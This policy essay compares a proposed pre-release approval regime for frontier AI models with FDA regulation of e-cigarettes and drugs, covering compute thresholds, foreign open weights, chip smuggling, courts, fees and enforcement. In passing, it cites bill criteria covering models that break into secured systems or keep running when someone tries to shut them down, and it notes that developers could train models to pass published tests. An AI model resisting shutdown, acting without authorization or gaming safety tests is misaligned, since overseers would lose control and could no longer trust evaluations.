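E-cigarette makers avoided the law by changing the source of their nicotine, and later by changing the molecule. An AI law that covers models trained with more than a set amount of computing power would give developers a reason to stay just below the threshold. The threshold would also become outdated. *Certified Safe* points out that a model with 7 billion parameters outperformed the best model of two years earlier, which had 280 billion. Parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, measure its size rather than the computing power used to train it, but better methods also let developers get more from the same amount of computing.

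An AI company that redesigns its product to avoid regulation should lose more business than Puff Bar did, because Puff Bar's young customers probably did not care where the nicotine came from. A developer that limits its training to stay below the threshold usually gives up some capability, which its customers pay for. The leading companies therefore have less reason to stay below it than companies a year or two behind, which can match an earlier frontier model with less computing.

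Congress could define the category by what models can do instead. According to Crowell & Moring, the Sanders-Casar bill's criteria for superintelligence include the ability to enter secured systems without authorization and to keep operating when a person tries to shut the system down. Such a definition, like Indiana's definition of nicotine analogues by their effects, is harder to design around. But a developer may not know what a model can do until after training it, so under this definition alone it could not tell beforehand whether to seek permission. A law could use computing power to decide who must apply before training and capabilities to decide who needs approval before release. Developers below the computing threshold would, however, have to test their models to find out whether the law applied.

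### Supply from outside the regulator's reach

Many illegal vapes come from China, and their closest counterpart in AI is a foreign model with published weights. TechCentral reports that the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Zhipu are approaching the frontier. Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, argues that security comes from broad access, and he released the company's latest model as open source. Customs officers can seize a shipment of vapes, but they cannot seize every copy of a model's weights, which can be duplicated for almost nothing.

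An AI regulator would have better control over intermediaries than the FDA does. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that a ban could reach the platforms where people download model weights, such as Hugging Face, and the cloud companies that run models for them. There are far fewer of these than there are gas stations and vape shops selling e-cigarettes. A ban would not stop someone who already had a copy of the model and suitable hardware, but it would probably keep most ordinary businesses from using it.

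Training an AI model is easier to monitor than e-cigarette manufacturing because it requires many specialized chips in large data centers, but such monitoring has limits. Lau and colleagues report that in November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule to address a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centers. A week later, the department added Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data center company, to a trade blacklist. Department agents had spent months investigating the company for suspected smuggling before the case passed to the Justice Department in late 2025. Monitoring chips also gives a government little control over a finished model, which needs much less hardware to run than to train.

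The supply of lawful products probably matters as well, since authorized e-cigarettes dominated sales only in tobacco flavor, where customers had plenty of lawful choices. If the United States held back American AI models for long periods while similar foreign ones remained easy to download, some users would switch. They would have less reason to switch if the approved models were better. Lawful e-cigarettes often lack that advantage for customers who want flavors such as mango.

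### Who is harmed, and when

An e-cigarette mostly harms the person who uses it, so keeping 90% of illegal vapes off the market would prevent roughly 90% of the harm they cause. But the worst dangers of AI fall on people who may never have used the model. One capable attacker with one copy could hurt thousands, so a rule that kept a dangerous model from 90% of its would-be users might prevent very little harm.

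This difference strengthens the argument for checking models in advance, because bystanders cannot protect themselves by refusing to buy the product, and the developer might be unable to pay for the damage after a catastrophe. But it also makes a badly enforced approval rule less useful for AI than for e-cigarettes. Partial enforcement would still help with harms that depend on the number of users, such as routine fraud.

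Unlike an e-cigarette in a warehouse, an AI model can also do harm before anyone sells it, through theft or internal use. Thalidomide is a closer parallel. FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations* recounts that FDA medical officer Frances Kelsey refused to approve the drug in the United States because the clinical evidence was insufficient. The company had nevertheless distributed it to nearly 20,000 American patients without the agency's knowledge, and the FDA later identified 17 cases of birth defects linked to it. In 1962 Congress responded by giving the FDA closer oversight of clinical investigations as well as sales. An AI law that covered only public release would likewise miss internal use and early trials with selected customers.

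### Entry costs

Most authorized e-cigarettes come from companies owned by cigarette makers. AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* predicts a similar advantage for large AI companies, which can absorb compliance costs more easily than start-ups. It also says companies would standardize their products to meet the requirements, leaving fewer ways to compete. The short list of authorized e-cigarettes fits that prediction. Tobacco Reporter's *The Takeaways*, an opinion piece, calls the result "a monoculture of uninspiring products" and recommends product standards with notification instead of individual approvals.

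For frontier AI, however, an application would cost little compared with the product. *Certified Safe* put the training cost of the most capable models in 2024 at more than $100 million and projected $1 billion by 2027. If an AI application cost $15 million, the top of the range that the pouch maker Enorama gave for its own industry, it would add 15% to the cost of a $100 million model and 1.5% to that of a $1 billion model. Few companies able to train such models would give up because of that expense.

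For large AI developers, delay would matter more than paperwork. The paperwork would be hardest on companies that adapt other developers' models or publish cheaper ones of their own. If a size threshold exempted these companies, one close to the threshold might decide not to grow past it.

### Courts and presidents

A vague approval standard for AI would let each new administration change the outcomes without changing the law. The deadline for e-cigarette applications moved four times, and in 2026 the president reportedly pressed the FDA commissioner to authorize flavored products faster. AI policy has been even less steady. Out of Control reports that Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said the administration was considering a requirement that advanced models be "proven safe" before release, "just like an FDA drug". The White House chief of staff then softened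 his statement. The June order ruled out mandatory licensing, yet the shutdown of Fable 5 followed within days.

AI companies may also be able to challenge an approval requirement under the First Amendment, which e-cigarette makers could invoke for their advertising claims but not for the device itself. AI models produce text and images, and Out of Control argues that requiring approval for the models resembles a prior restraint, a government ban on speech before anyone hears it. A court that agreed could strike down the whole approval requirement, not just a single denial. The argument seems stronger against a regulator that judges the opinions in a model's output than against one that tests whether the model can help build a weapon.

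The courts would probably give an AI developer less practical help than they gave e-cigarette companies. NicQuid won its case six years after applying, when its products could still have found buyers. A frontier model would be obsolete long before such a case ended, so its developer would have a strong reason to negotiate with the administration instead of suing. That would increase the president's influence. Anthropic's draft bill would partly address this by requiring a judge's order, though a judge deciding quickly would have little time to examine disputed technical evidence.

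### What the history of drug approval adds

Drug approval helps separate the general problems of approval from those specific to e-cigarettes. In 1962 Congress began requiring proof that new drugs were effective, not just safe. According to the FDA, about 4,000 drugs it had approved only for safety were still on the market. The agency contracted with the National Academy of Sciences to review them in a project later known as the Drug Efficacy Study Implementation, or DESI. Thirty panels of six experts assessed about 3,400 formulations and 16,000 approved uses between 1966 and 1969.

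The panels found only 12% of the drugs effective for everything their makers claimed. The FDA then had to act on those findings, analyze further data and fight companies in hearings and court. By 1984 it had completed 98% of the program and concluded that about a third of the drugs approved between 1938 and 1962 were ineffective.

| | Drugs after 1962 | E-cigarettes after 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Products to review | About 3,400 formulations | Nearly 6.7 million by the 2020 deadline |
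| Earlier FDA review | For safety | None |
| Sale during review | Allowed | Often tolerated, though illegal |
| Progress | 98% complete after 22 years | Decisions on over 99% of 26 million products by 2023, very few after a full scientific review |

Some cases lasted much longer. FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)* includes a final decision from April 2022 in a docket that dates from 1975. It lists six entries under open proceedings, including one for amphetamines, and says that these drugs may stay on the market. A long and awkward transition therefore seems to be a general risk when a legislature requires approval for products already in use.

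The large illegal market does not seem to follow from approval in the same way. The DESI drugs had passed a safety review, and 85% of those still on the market were prescription drugs, which patients get through doctors and pharmacists. Flavored vapes are sold openly, and their customers usually know what they want. AI has both kinds of user. A hospital or bank might insist on an approved model, much as a pharmacist does with drugs, but a hobbyist can download whatever is available.

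Delay is a more general problem. According to Out of Control, the FDA approved propranolol, a heart drug, in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, but did not approve it for high blood pressure and angina until 1978. The essay cites estimates that delays to this family of drugs caused thousands of deaths a year. The FDA says the debate over slow approvals "dissipated" after 1992, when companies began paying fees and the agency committed itself to review goals. The FDA is not a neutral source, and critics still complain of delay. But the arrangement gave the agency more money and targets to meet. E-cigarette makers, by contrast, pay no user fees, and the FDA routinely misses its deadline for reviewing their applications.

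Drug approval also pushed companies to learn more about their products. According to the FDA, many set up rigorous research programs with controlled trials for the first time after the 1962 law. The FDA notes in another account that even the 1938 law let officials hold back a drug until they received more data, though it did not specify which tests a company had to run. *Certified Safe* argues that approval produces knowledge for consumers, citing work by Daniel Carpenter, a scholar of the FDA, and two co-authors. Developers share safety information because they need the regulator's trust to reach the market.

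That incentive failed for much of the e-cigarette industry. JUUL and Glas ran trials, but most applicants supplied no adequate comparison between flavors, and many importers never applied. Companies produce good evidence for approval when they expect to lose sales without it. Frontier AI developers are few, well known and dependent on large customers, so in this respect they resemble drug companies more than vape importers.

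Carpenter and Carson Ezell applied the idea to AI in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). *Certified Safe* cites them on the difficulty of writing a sufficiently comprehensive list of requirements when the risks are new. If the list omits an important danger, a developer can produce all the evidence the regulator asks for and still release an unsafe model. For approval to work, the regulator would therefore need a way to find and add missing requirements, both during a review and after release.

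### Design choices and their costs

Congress could set a date after which nobody may offer a covered model without approval, even if an application is pending, as it did for synthetic nicotine. If the regulator fell behind, businesses and other users could lose models they depended on, and the regulator would be under pressure to pass weak applications before the deadline. Congress could soften the rule by treating an application as approved if the regulator did not act in time. Under the 1938 drug law, an application took effect after 60 days unless the FDA intervened. But an overworked regulator could then let a dangerous model through by default, and Congress abandoned that approach for drugs in 1962.

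A law could also require the regulator to publish its tests, and the results it expects, before it accepts any application. The Federal Aviation Administration similarly publishes circulars explaining how applicants can show that aircraft comply with common requirements. Developers would know what to prepare for, unlike the makers of flavored e-liquids in 2020. But the regulator would take longer to start, and some developers would train their models to pass the published tests without making the models safer. *Certified Safe* suggests that the regulator build up a private set of experiments and keep secret which of the developer's own experiments it will repeat. This would make cheating harder but the outcome less predictable.

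The published tests would need regular revision. If each revision applied only to models whose training began after it, developers would not face new demands halfway through an application. But models already in training could pass despite a newly discovered danger, unless the regulator had a separate emergency power to stop them.

Fees from applicants could pay for specialists and for meeting deadlines. Under Representative Jayapal's proposal, charter fees would fund the new authority, according to Broadband Breakfast. But with so few developers, the regulator might depend on each of them. If five companies each paid $20 million of a $100 million budget, losing one would reduce the regulator's income by a fifth. Congress could promise to cover any shortfall with taxpayers' money. A flat fee would also be a greater burden on smaller developers, and *Certified Safe* notes that they may need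 subsidies.

Finally, Congress could fund enforcement together with review, since the FDA's slow reviews and weak enforcement made each other worse. Inspectors could check that a developer had released the same model it submitted for testing, look for undisclosed internal use, and order hosting platforms to remove unapproved models. Funding these inspections would require either a larger budget or fewer reviewers. Inspectors would also need access to trade secrets and possibly to model weights, which would make the regulator a target for thieves.

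States could do some of the enforcement, as they have with e-cigarette directories, but AI legislation may leave them less power to do so than tobacco law does. The Senate draft that Stan described in September 2026 would override state AI laws, and Anthropic's draft would override some of them, including rules on outside evaluation and incident reporting, according to Baker Botts. A single national rule would spare developers from meeting up to fifty sets of requirements, but states would be less able to make up for weak federal enforcement if it failed as it did with vapes.
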